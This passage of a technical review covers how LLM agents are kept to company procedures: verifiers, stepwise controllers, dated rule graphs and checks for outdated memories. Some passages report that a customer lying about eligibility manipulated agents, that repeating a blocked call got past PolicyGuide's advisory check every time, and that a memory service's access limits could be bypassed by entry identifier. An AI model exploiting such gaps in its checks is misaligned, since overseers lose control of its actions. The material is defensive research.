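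FlowAgent is an earlier system that keeps the procedure in the agent's context and adds some checks on tool calls. It scored 0.350 on the same 40 telecom tasks, using the same graph in its own format. In *PolicyGuard*, a separate verifier also did better than self-review. Pass^4 rose from 0.460 to 0.500 when the agent reviewed its own airline calls with the same policy and checklist, and to 0.580 with the verifier.

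Pass^4 doesn't measure how an agent reaches its result, so Kang and colleagues also checked whether the telecom agents had followed the procedure. Two of the researchers independently listed the required steps and their order, then reconciled their lists. Each system had 160 runs.

| System | Right outcome | Right outcome and full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
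| Graph in the agent's instructions | 78 | 63 |
| Verifier with the policy text | 104 | 68 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

PolicyGuard didn't make the agent follow the procedure more often here, as expected from the theorem. Putting the graph in the agent's instructions didn't increase the number of right outcomes, but it more than doubled the number of runs that both reached the right outcome and followed the procedure, a benefit that the Pass^4 figures don't fully reflect. The agent had the most such runs with PolicyGuide, but it still broke the procedure in 52 of its 142 successful runs with that system, and the researchers haven't established why.

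Other models can use the graph that GPT-5.4 wrote. On airline tasks, it raised Pass^4 from 0.480 to 0.680 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.720 to 0.780 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. PolicyGuard also reached 0.780 with Claude, so tracking the procedure brought no improvement over PolicyGuard in that case. The researchers didn't test other models with the graph for telecom tasks, where tracking matters most.

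PolicyGuide also made the airline agent harder to manipulate. In 80 runs in which a simulated customer lied about their eligibility, the attack succeeded 7 times with PolicyGuide, compared with 10 with PolicyGuard and 16 with no verifier. Requiring evidence from tools probably helps, since a customer's claim can't complete a step.

The verifier runs 7 to 12 times per task, costs 34 to 56 cents, and makes a conversation take more than five times as long, with the average retail task taking 194 seconds instead of 35. PolicyGuard runs a little over once per airline task, adds about 13 seconds, and costs about one cent. For a policy with few ordered steps, PolicyGuard gives most of the benefit at a small fraction of the price.

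### One step's rules at a time

PolicyGuide leaves the agent in charge of the conversation and advises it from outside. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design from the bank BMO Financial Group, which is trying it in an internal pilot. A coordinator made of ordinary code moves through the graph and calls a model to do one step at a time. Each node has its own rules and tools, a required format for the result and the evidence, and a list of permitted next steps. The coordinator gives the model the node's rules and a copy of the shared record, checks the result against the required format, saves it and selects the next node.

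In the furniture procedure, the node for collecting quotes would offer a tool for requesting quotes but none for placing orders, so the agent couldn't order early even if it ignored every instruction. *COVENANT* (2026) similarly has a controller follow a graph compiled from written instructions, so the model doesn't have to reinterpret the whole procedure as it works.

Luo and colleagues compared STAGE with a single agent that had the complete policy and managed the procedure itself. They used inexpensive models, four for the public tests and three for the bank's own tests. The table shows the range of Pass^3 across models, where Pass^3 is the percentage of cases that succeeded in all three runs.

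| Workflow | Size of graph | Single agent | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of referral bonuses | 6 steps in a row | 73–88 | 89–96 |
| τ²-bench retail | 5 nodes, 1 decision | 28–60 | 65–73 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 13 nodes, 2 decisions | 25–33 | 58–93 |
| Disputed card payments | 26 nodes, 9 decisions | 24–54 | 70–96 |
| Fraudulent payslips | 25 nodes, 5 decisions | 18–28 | 63–82 |

STAGE improved the result for every model on every workflow. The retail gains are surprising, given how little PolicyGuide achieved on the full set of retail tasks. Few retail rules depend on order, so STAGE must also help in another way, probably by showing the model less at a time.

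In a further test that supports this, Luo and colleagues kept the same graph but gave the model the whole policy at every node. In a separate variant, they kept the short rules but let the model choose any node next. The table shows Pass^3 in percent.

| Workflow and model | Single agent | Whole policy at every node | Model chooses the next node | STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 92.5 |
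| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 72.5 |
| Card disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 96.0 |
| Card disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 90.0 |

With the whole policy at every node, Haiku did no better than the single agent, so the graph didn't help that model without the selection of rules. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a full rulebook with only the rules for the current step. But in STAGE a model assigned the rules to nodes in advance and people reviewed the assignments, so the test leaves out the retrieval errors that would come from searching for rules. Luo and colleagues also suggest that the full policy may exceed what such inexpensive models can handle, in which case giving a stronger model the full policy would reduce its performance less.

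Measuring only outcomes can miss frequent failures to follow the required procedure. In the bank's card disputes with the longest procedures, the single agent reached the right outcome without attempting a forbidden action in 72% to 77% of runs, but it never completed all the required steps in the required order with any of the three models. STAGE completed them in order in 70% to 91% of runs.

Some of the advantage over the single agent may come from how Claude Opus 4.8 read the policy when it drafted the graphs, since it is a much stronger model than those that did the work. Its reading can't explain the differences between the versions that share a graph. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on the bank's own policies because the policies are confidential.

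With Haiku, STAGE cost 5 to 14 times as much as the single agent, because a node has to write up its findings and start again if the result is invalid. With Gemma 4, it cost 0.8 to 1.3 times as much. Giving each node only its own rules, rather than the whole policy, reduced the cost by 26% to 83%.

### Where tracking fails

Both systems can only follow the procedure that is in the graph. Luo and colleagues warn that an error there makes the agent follow the same wrong procedure in every case. The PolicyGuard paper compares its generated airline checklists with the policy and reports that they state 34 of 43 requirements exactly, state eight partly and omit one. The omitted requirement bans changing cabin class after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also allowed some customers three free bags when the policy allows four. PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide both show the verifier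 the original policy as well, so it has a chance to notice such errors. In STAGE, a model at one node can't see a rule attached to another node.

The verifier can also make mistakes when the graph is correct. In one PolicyGuard error, the verifier accepted the agent's unsupported claim that a flight existed, and the change failed only because the booking system rejected it. In another, the verifier blocked a change because the customer had agreed in a full sentence instead of replying with the single word "yes".

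PolicyGuide's interventions are advisory too. It intercepts the first unauthorised data-changing call after each customer message, then lets further attempts through until the next message. Kang and colleagues tested this at 13 points in recorded conversations by forcing the agent to repeat the blocked call, and every repeat went through. If the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. The purchasing company would still need a blocking check on the order tool.

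The schedule is a bigger problem for an agent that works alone. PolicyGuide checks the agent's position when a customer writes, which in customer service happens every few steps. A purchasing agent may receive one request and take forty actions before anyone writes to it again, so it could finish the whole negotiation between two checks. To meet the theorem's condition, the company would have to run the verifier before each step that could break the procedure. At about five cents per call, forty checks would cost two dollars per purchase.

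Some requests don't fit any path. If only two vendors on the approved list sell the chairs, the agent can't complete the step that requires three quotes, and a verifier that stops at the first incomplete step will keep returning an instruction to get another quote. PolicyGuide's graphs have two exits, a refusal for requests that the policy doesn't support and a transfer to a person. But the verifier can use an exit too readily. Of PolicyGuide's 18 failures in the 160 telecom runs, 10 ended with a transfer although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the transcript mentions that a transfer is needed, but the agent didn't make the transfer before the verifier was next due to run.

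Letting the model choose its own next step would be more flexible, but that change lowered STAGE's results by 12 to 56 percentage points. The company can instead add a branch to the graph whenever a new kind of case comes up, such as "if fewer than three vendors are available, ask the purchasing manager". Luo and colleagues haven't measured how much work it takes to write such graphs or update them when the policy changes.

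## Keeping rules current and catching stale ones

On 5 March the purchasing agent prepares its 12,000-euro order for office chairs. If the search returns the old limit of 15,000 euros, the order goes through without a manager's approval. The model follows that limit, a blocking check that reads the same graph doesn't stop the order, and the log records the purchase as compliant.

The old limit can reach the agent in four ways:

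| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nobody updated the graph | The handbook changed on 1 March, but the graph still contains only the 15,000-euro limit |
| The search returned the old rule | The graph contains both limits, and the search ignores which one is in force |
| A copy outlived the rule | In January the agent saved a note that orders up to 15,000 euros need no approval |
| The rule changed during the task | The agent retrieved the limit on 28 February and places the order on 5 March |

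Searching again before each step mainly helps when a rule changes during the task. It can't find a rule that nobody has entered, and it can return an outdated rule at step 40 as easily as at step 1.

### When a rule applied and when the graph contained it

The graph has to keep old rules and record when each one applied, because an auditor who checks an order from 20 February has to apply the limit in force that day. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which someone needs to know what the policy was when a contract was signed.

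Databases store two separate periods for a rule. Its valid time is when it applied in the world, and its transaction time is when the database contained it in that form. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that keeps both for every entry. When an entry changes, the store closes the old version and adds a new one. It never physically removes anything.

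Suppose the old limit took effect on 1 January, and an employee enters the new one a week late, on 8 March. The graph then contains three versions:

| Limit | In force | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 euros | from 1 January, no end date | 1 January to 8 March |
| 15,000 euros | 1 January to 1 March | since 8 March |
| 10,000 euros | from 1 March | since 8 March |

Each period includes its first day and excludes its last. To find the rule for an action on date $d$, using what the graph contained on date $k$, software selects the versions for which

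$$\text{valid from} \le d < \text{valid to} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{recorded from} \le k < \text{recorded to}$$

For the chairs, $d$ is 5 March. With $k$ also set to 5 March, the query returns 15,000 euros, the limit the agent received. With $k$ set to 10 March, it returns 10,000 euros, the limit that actually applied. An auditor who runs both queries can see that the agent followed the graph and that the graph was updated late. *post-graph-rag* (2026) argues for storing both periods because a company that has to explain a decision needs to reconstruct the information it had at the time.

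Systems differ in when they end an old entry. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes one that ends the old fact's validity when the new fact enters the store. In *SodaMem* (2026), the old fact ends when the new one takes effect. Rules need the second method because companies often announce them in advance. If the finance department had entered the new limit on 20 February with a start date of 1 March, the ElephantBroker method would have ended the old limit nine days early and left no approval rule in force until March. If the department had entered it late, on 8 March, the same method would have made the old limit look valid until that day, and the audit would have found nothing wrong with the order.

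SodaMem also warns against strict date filters. People misremember dates, so a search restricted to "two months ago" can miss the right fact from three months ago. SodaMem therefore ranks facts with a matching date higher instead of requiring a match, though it still excludes facts it has marked as invalid. The date of a purchase comes from the system clock, so a strict filter is safer there, as long as every rule has a start date.

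### Why wording can't show which rule is newer

The old and new approval rules differ in little more than a number, so searching by wording can't show which is current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured this problem on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted the original had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for statements that reworded it. The difference is too small to mean much with so few pairs, but the two groups overlapped so much that no similarity threshold could separate duplicates from contradictions with more than 67% accuracy.

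Yadav's own system, MemStrata, makes this decision by breaking each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, rather than by measuring similarity. When a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system closes the old entry and searches only the new one. Yadav tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 facts about software. In each test, the system received a fact, then the same fact with only the value changed, then a question about the current value. The table shows the percentage of questions that a small model answered with the old value.

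| Facts that changed | Ordinary retrieval, model may decline | Ordinary retrieval, model must answer | MemStrata, model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and locations in code | 10 | 40 | 3 |
| Configuration values | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Software versions | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Web addresses and parameters of services | 30 | 35 | 0 |

The low figures in the first column are partly due to refusals. On configuration values, the model attempted only 6 of the 20 questions. Yadav attributes the low rate for software versions to lucky guessing, since picking the higher version number usually gives the newer one. Picking the higher number would be wrong for the purchasing company, whose new limit is lower than the old one.

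In two variants, a language model judged whether the new statement contradicted an old one after software had compared their similarity. Even when the answering model was free to decline, these variants gave the old value in 25% to 60% of cases, which was worse than ordinary retrieval.

MemStrata's results depend on simple sentences with one changeable value. It handled about 97% of those correctly, but on a messier set of contradictions it extracted the necessary parts only about 44% of the time, and Yadav left that set out of the results. Rules are even messier. If the key were just "orders" and "approval limit", the IT department's 5,000-euro rule would replace the finance department's company-wide rule, so the key would also have to include whom the rule binds and who issued it. A company that writes its own rules can more easily have the person who enters a new rule add the "supersedes"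 link.

Similarity to an existing rule can also keep a new rule out of the graph. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that several of them build. They wrote 200 pairs of contradictory facts to it. A duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the service could check them for contradictions. Both facts entered the store for 90 pairs, and the service correctly marked the older fact as outdated in all 90.

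Some of those writes really were duplicates, because the test texts lacked variety, and the researchers couldn't separate them from the contradictions. Their explanation of the flaw is still convincing, since a contradiction often looks like a near-duplicate with one changed value. They propose checking for contradictions before duplicates. The purchasing company should also query the graph after each change. If a search dated 1 March still returns 15,000 euros, the new limit hasn't reached the graph, even if someone tried to enter it.

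### When the search ignores the store's own marks

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database that records when each was true, so the correct answers don't depend on a model's judgement. Each system received the facts in chronological order and then had to find the current one. On 468 test facts, plain similarity search ranked the current version first for 46% of questions and an outdated version first for 53%.

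Murshed also tested several published memory systems on 150 of these facts. One was Graphiti, an open-source knowledge graph for agents that *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) cites as an example of storing both periods. When a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti marks the old link as invalid and keeps it. It did this fairly well, marking 157 links as invalid for 179 replaced facts. But its default search ignores the marks, and it ranked an invalid link above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions.

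| Search | Current fact ranked first | Questions answered correctly by Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7% | 59.3% |
| Plain similarity search | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83.3% | 89.3% |

The improvement in the last row came from reordering results that Graphiti had already returned, with no new data or extra model call. Graphiti has a validity filter, but a developer has to turn it on. A company that buys a graph with full validity periods and maintains it carefully could therefore still give its agents old rules.

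In a harder version of the test, later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. Graphiti often failed to connect these to the full name, and the share of top results that were current fell to 64%, even with valid facts ranked first. The same failure could occur if a handbook refers to "purchase orders" and a later memo to "POs".

The other systems failed in different ways. Mem0, a widely used memory system, had a step for updating old entries in one release, but Murshed found that a later release no longer ran it when adding new facts, and stored 857 memories for 329 statements. ERASE, a method that edits or deletes old entries, did best of the four, ranking the current fact first for 95% of questions. But when a smaller model made the edits, ERASE also deleted facts about other people, and the search found no version of the fact for 13% of questions.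 The risk of losing rules this way is a strong reason to mark old rules as outdated instead of deleting them. The change in Mem0 is a reason to repeat a test for old rules after every software update.

### Both versions in the context

Ranking the current rule first may not be enough if the old one is still on the list. Murshed gave two models the top five results from different searches and asked for the current fact. These are the percentages for the 468 test facts, with correct answers from Qwen2.5 14B:

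| Search | Current fact ranked first | Correct without dates | Correct with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 46 | 56 | 96 |
| Similarity, then the newer of the top two first | 93 | 33 | 96 |
| Right subject, newest first, old versions kept | 99 | 33 | 98 |
| Right subject, newest first, old versions removed | 99 | 98 | 98 |

The searches in the last two rows returned the same top result for every question and differed only in what came below it. Without dates, Qwen answered 33% of the questions correctly when the old versions were included and 98% when they were left out. GLM-4.6 was less sensitive, with 68% and 98%. Qwen was also affected by the order of the list. When Murshed reversed it, moving the newer fact ahead in the search helped Qwen instead of hurting it.

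Showing the year next to each fact almost eliminated the problem, because the models could then resolve the contradiction themselves. In this test, dating the versions therefore worked about as well as removing the old ones. For the purchase, software can do both by removing the old limit and writing "in force since 1 March" next to the new one. It should also remove or replace any old limit it injected at an earlier step. If it uses a session record to avoid delivering the same rule twice, it has to treat a new version as undelivered.

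The test didn't cover rules that are recorded before they take effect. Each fact arrived when it became true, so the newest version was always the current one. On 25 February, a search that preferred the newest entry would return the 10,000-euro limit a few days before it applied. The search has to check that the action's date falls within the rule's validity period.

### Notes that outlive their source

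A correct graph doesn't help if the agent relies on an old note of its own. The note may link to the record it came from, so the agent could check it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents use such links when they can't follow all of them.

In the main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business with declining results, and has five possible actions. One memory, from a record of day 31, states that a targeted discount hurt customer retention and that nobody should use it again. On day 68 a newer record withdraws the ban, but nobody updates the memory. On day 76 the agent chooses two of the six memories to check, and for each one it receives the original record and any newer record that replaced it. On day 79 a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent must choose an action.

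The agents, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, checked the ban's source in 20% of episodes in the first run and 23% in the second, less often than the 33% expected from choosing two memories at random. When Nakayashiki removed the ban from the wording of the same memory, they checked its source in 67% and 73% of episodes. A memory that states a firm conclusion may look as if it needs no checking, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

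Because they hadn't seen the newer record, the agents followed the withdrawn ban in 77.3% of episodes in the first run, and in 74.7% both in a repetition with new wording and in a procurement scenario. In the first two runs, the agents that chose to check the ban made the decision supported by the newer record in all 69 episodes. Those that didn't check it made that decision in only 3 of 231.

Nakayashiki then gave the agents two records again, but one was always the source of the ban. The table shows the percentage of decisions that agreed with the current record.

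| Run | Agent chooses both checks | One check goes to the ban | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 22.7 | 96.7 | 74.0 |
| New wording | 25.3 | 98.0 | 72.7 |
| Procurement | 25.3 | 86.7 | 61.3 |
| Procurement, corrected | 24.0 | 97.3 | 73.3 |
| Ten other models | 36.8 | 98.8 | 62.0 |

In the procurement scenario, a memory rules out a cheap vendor because of unreliable deliveries, and two later quarters of data show that deliveries have improved. The original text mistakenly gave the company three days before its supply contract expired, when the vendor needed six weeks to start, so some agents had a good reason to reject the vendor even after reading the new data. Nakayashiki kept the original result and ran a corrected version.

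All ten of the other models gained, from 12 points for Grok 4.6 to 100 points for gpt-oss-120b and Hunyuan HY3. The size of the gain depended almost entirely on how often a model had skipped the ban when it chose for itself. When the source confirmed the ban, the extra check barely changed decisions, so it did little harm.

Directing the check this way requires knowing which memory matters, and an ordinary agent doesn't know that. Nakayashiki therefore tried a one-sentence instruction that anyone could use. It told agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the possible actions. In a store where three memories stated constraints, one of them out of date, the instruction raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150.

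The instruction works by directing agents to constraints, but it doesn't identify which one is out of date. With two checks for three constraints, agents choosing at random would check the outdated one two times out of three. With one check, the agents chose the outdated ban in 44% of episodes, compared with 33% by chance. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each memory didn't measurably help. The agents shifted some of their checks to a memory that still agreed with its source, although that source had also changed.

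Giving the agents more checks largely removed the problem. They looked at the ban's source in 5% of episodes when they had one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. With four checks, directing one of the checks to the ban added only 10.7 points.

Nakayashiki used small, scripted stores of six memories and wrote the outdated rule into them, so the results don't show how often agents work from outdated rules in practice. The outdated rule also always banned the tempting action. If it had concerned something else, an agent that followed the one-sentence instruction might have spent both checks on valid constraints. The outdated rule was too strict in every scenario, so agents that followed it missed an opportunity. The purchasing agent's old note, "Orders up to 15,000 euros need no approval", is instead too lenient. It reads as a permission, so an agent told to check prohibitions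 might skip it.

The company can avoid most of this by taking the choice away from the agent. If each note includes the identifier and version of its rule, software can compare all six with the graph in six quick lookups. Better still, the agent can save only the identifier and retrieve the rule's text each time.

### Copies under other names, and rules that end without a successor

Software can compare a note with its source only if it knows that the note is a copy. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) used 40 invented people to examine what several memory systems record about information that no longer applies, such as a hike that a user plans and then cancels. For questions where outdated information mattered, 35 of 89 sets of search results contained an entry that still stated the old value and was not marked as outdated. Of 272 outdated entries that the researchers examined,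 187 were under a different attribute name from the marked version, so extending each correct mark to matching entries with the same name changed only 1 of 452 sets of results.

In the purchasing company, the 15,000-euro limit might also appear in a guide for new employees, under "furniture". Closing the approval rule in the graph wouldn't change that copy. A link from the guide to clause 4.2 would let software list the guide when the clause changes, but someone has to create the link when they write the guide.

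A rule can also end without being replaced. If the company abolished its exemption for safety equipment in this way, a search that keeps only the newest entry on each subject would still return the exemption. Mullick and Tüzün tested a search of this kind on 26 questions about cancelled plans, and it didn't find the relevant cancelled record for any of them. Their mapping of Graphiti's records couldn't express a cancellation. For the changes it could express, Graphiti had marked the relevant information as invalid in 13 of 34 cases, and in another 11 it had never extracted it from the text. This result is much worse than the one in Murshed's test, probably because Murshed's facts were short sentences from a template.

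An agent with an old note may need to see that a rule has ended. Mullick and Tüzün added a lookup that matched the question to a list of names with outdated content, then fetched the marked records. It retrieved the relevant outdated record for 85 of 104 questions, compared with 54 for an ordinary top-five search. They didn't test whether this improved the agents' answers, and Murshed's results suggest that the mark has to be clearly visible. For the purchase, a line such as "The 15,000-euro limit ended on 1 March" would contradict the agent's old note without giving it a second rule to choose from.

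### Rules that change while agents are working

When someone changes a rule, several agents may already be working from the old one. In MemClaw, a new entry written in the service's strictest mode was available to other agents after a median of 0.8 seconds, about as long as one search takes. Margalit and colleagues measured this delay on only eight facts under light load. The service marked the contradicted entry as outdated in a separate step, within about six seconds, so a search could return both versions for a few seconds. An ordinary database can avoid this overlap by closing the old rule and adding the new one in a single transaction.

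Text that agents have already retrieved is a bigger problem, because it can stay in their context for hours. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test of a change during a task. Its system records which source each memory came from, including memories that summarise other memories. When someone withdraws permission to use a source, the system can use these records to find everything that depends on it. It checks permissions when an agent searches and checks the supporting memories again just before the agent acts.

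The test included 450 simulated tasks in which someone withdrew a permission during the work. The table shows how often each system still allowed the action that the permission had covered.

| System | Allowed after withdrawal (%) |
|---|---|
| Similarity search over a shared memory | 47.6 |
| Permissions stored on each memory, without tracing sources | 39.3 |
| Tracing of sources, only before high-risk actions | 23.8 |
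| MAP-Graph without the check before the action | 35.1 |
| MAP-Graph | 0 |

The comparison supports both tracing sources and checking again before the action. MAP-Graph also allowed 90% of the actions in harmless tasks, so it didn't succeed by refusing everything. But the tasks were synthetic, the agents used a 7-billion-parameter model, and each system ran only once. Every withdrawal arrived as an explicit, machine-readable event, which makes the 0% less surprising. MAP-Graph also can't replace an old rule with a new one, because it only adds entries and withdraws permissions.

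Before ranking memories, MAP-Graph removes those the agent is not allowed to read. When Wang and colleagues turned this filter off, task success rose from 95% to 96%, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden memory succeeded. The less secure version would have looked better on task success alone. Outdated rules should also be removed before ranking, because if they only lose points, a close match in wording can still put one at the top.

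A rule change during the work can also affect earlier decisions. If the limit falls while the order is waiting, an order that needed no approval now needs one, and an approval the agent already has may have lapsed. The company has to decide whether the request date or the order date determines which rule applies, and write that into the rule.

### Who may change the graph

Anyone who can edit the approval rule can change what every purchasing agent is allowed to do, by mistake or on purpose. So an agent shouldn't have permission to edit the rules that govern it. If it reads in an email that the limit has changed, it can report this to the finance department, which owns the rule. The department can then have one employee enter the change and another confirm it, at least when the change loosens a rule.

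MemClaw's documentation divides agents into four levels of trust. The lowest level allows only reading, the second allows writing within the agent's own group, the third allows reading in other groups, and the fourth allows writing in them. Margalit and colleagues found that the service didn't fully enforce these levels, because an agent with too low a level could still read another group's entry if it had the entry's identifier. The service identified the agent making each request, but the code that fetched single entries didn't use that information. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and 36 repeated attempts then failed.

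The fault affected read access, and the team didn't test unauthorised changes. It still shows that a company should test every route into its graph, because a restriction on searches may not cover direct requests. The team was testing its own service, but it reported the fault prominently.

The graph also needs to record each entry's provenance, or where it came from. Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before, and could trace all 50 back to the start with the right author at every step. This shows a service can preserve authorship, but the named author may still have made a typing error or lacked the authority to change the rule. The entry for the approval limit should include who made the change, who confirmed it, and the exact handbook passage.

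### A procedure for the purchase

These findings suggest how the company should handle its approval rule:

1. Enter the change properly. The new rule gets a start date, a source and a link to the rule it replaces. Software then runs a test order for 12,000 euros against the graph and confirms that it requires approval. None of the studies tested such a confirmation, but it would catch a write that a duplicate filter had rejected.
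2. Filter by validity before ranking. The search discards every rule that isn't in force on the date of the action and ranks only what remains. The tests of Graphiti and MemStrata support this for facts about people and software, but neither used governance rules.
3. Show the model one version, with its date. Murshed's experiments support both the removal of old versions and the use of dates.
4. Check again before a consequential action. Just before the order goes out, software compares the rule in the agent's context with the current entry in the graph, and the entry with the handbook's version number. If either differs, it stops the order and retrieves the rule again. Nakayashiki's directed checks and MAP-Graph's final check support looking at the source at this point, though neither study compared rule versions.
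5. Record the version behind each decision. The log entry should identify the rule and not just state that the order complied.

The comparison with the handbook is necessary because a graph that nobody has updated always agrees with itself. It works only if the finance department gives the handbook a new version number with every change. The log entry for the chairs could look like this:

```
order            office chairs, 12,000 euros
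time of check    5 March, 10:42
rule             approval limit, version 2: above 10,000 euros
in force from    1 March
source           handbook, clause 4.2
decision         wait for a manager's approval
```

Nobody has tested all five steps together or measured how much the log entries help. But the entries would clearly be useful in the case of the late update. If the employee enters the new limit on 8 March, software can search the log for orders between 1 and 8 March that relied on version 1. It can then send a manager every order above 10,000 and up to 15,000 euros, including the chair order, while there may still be time to cancel them.
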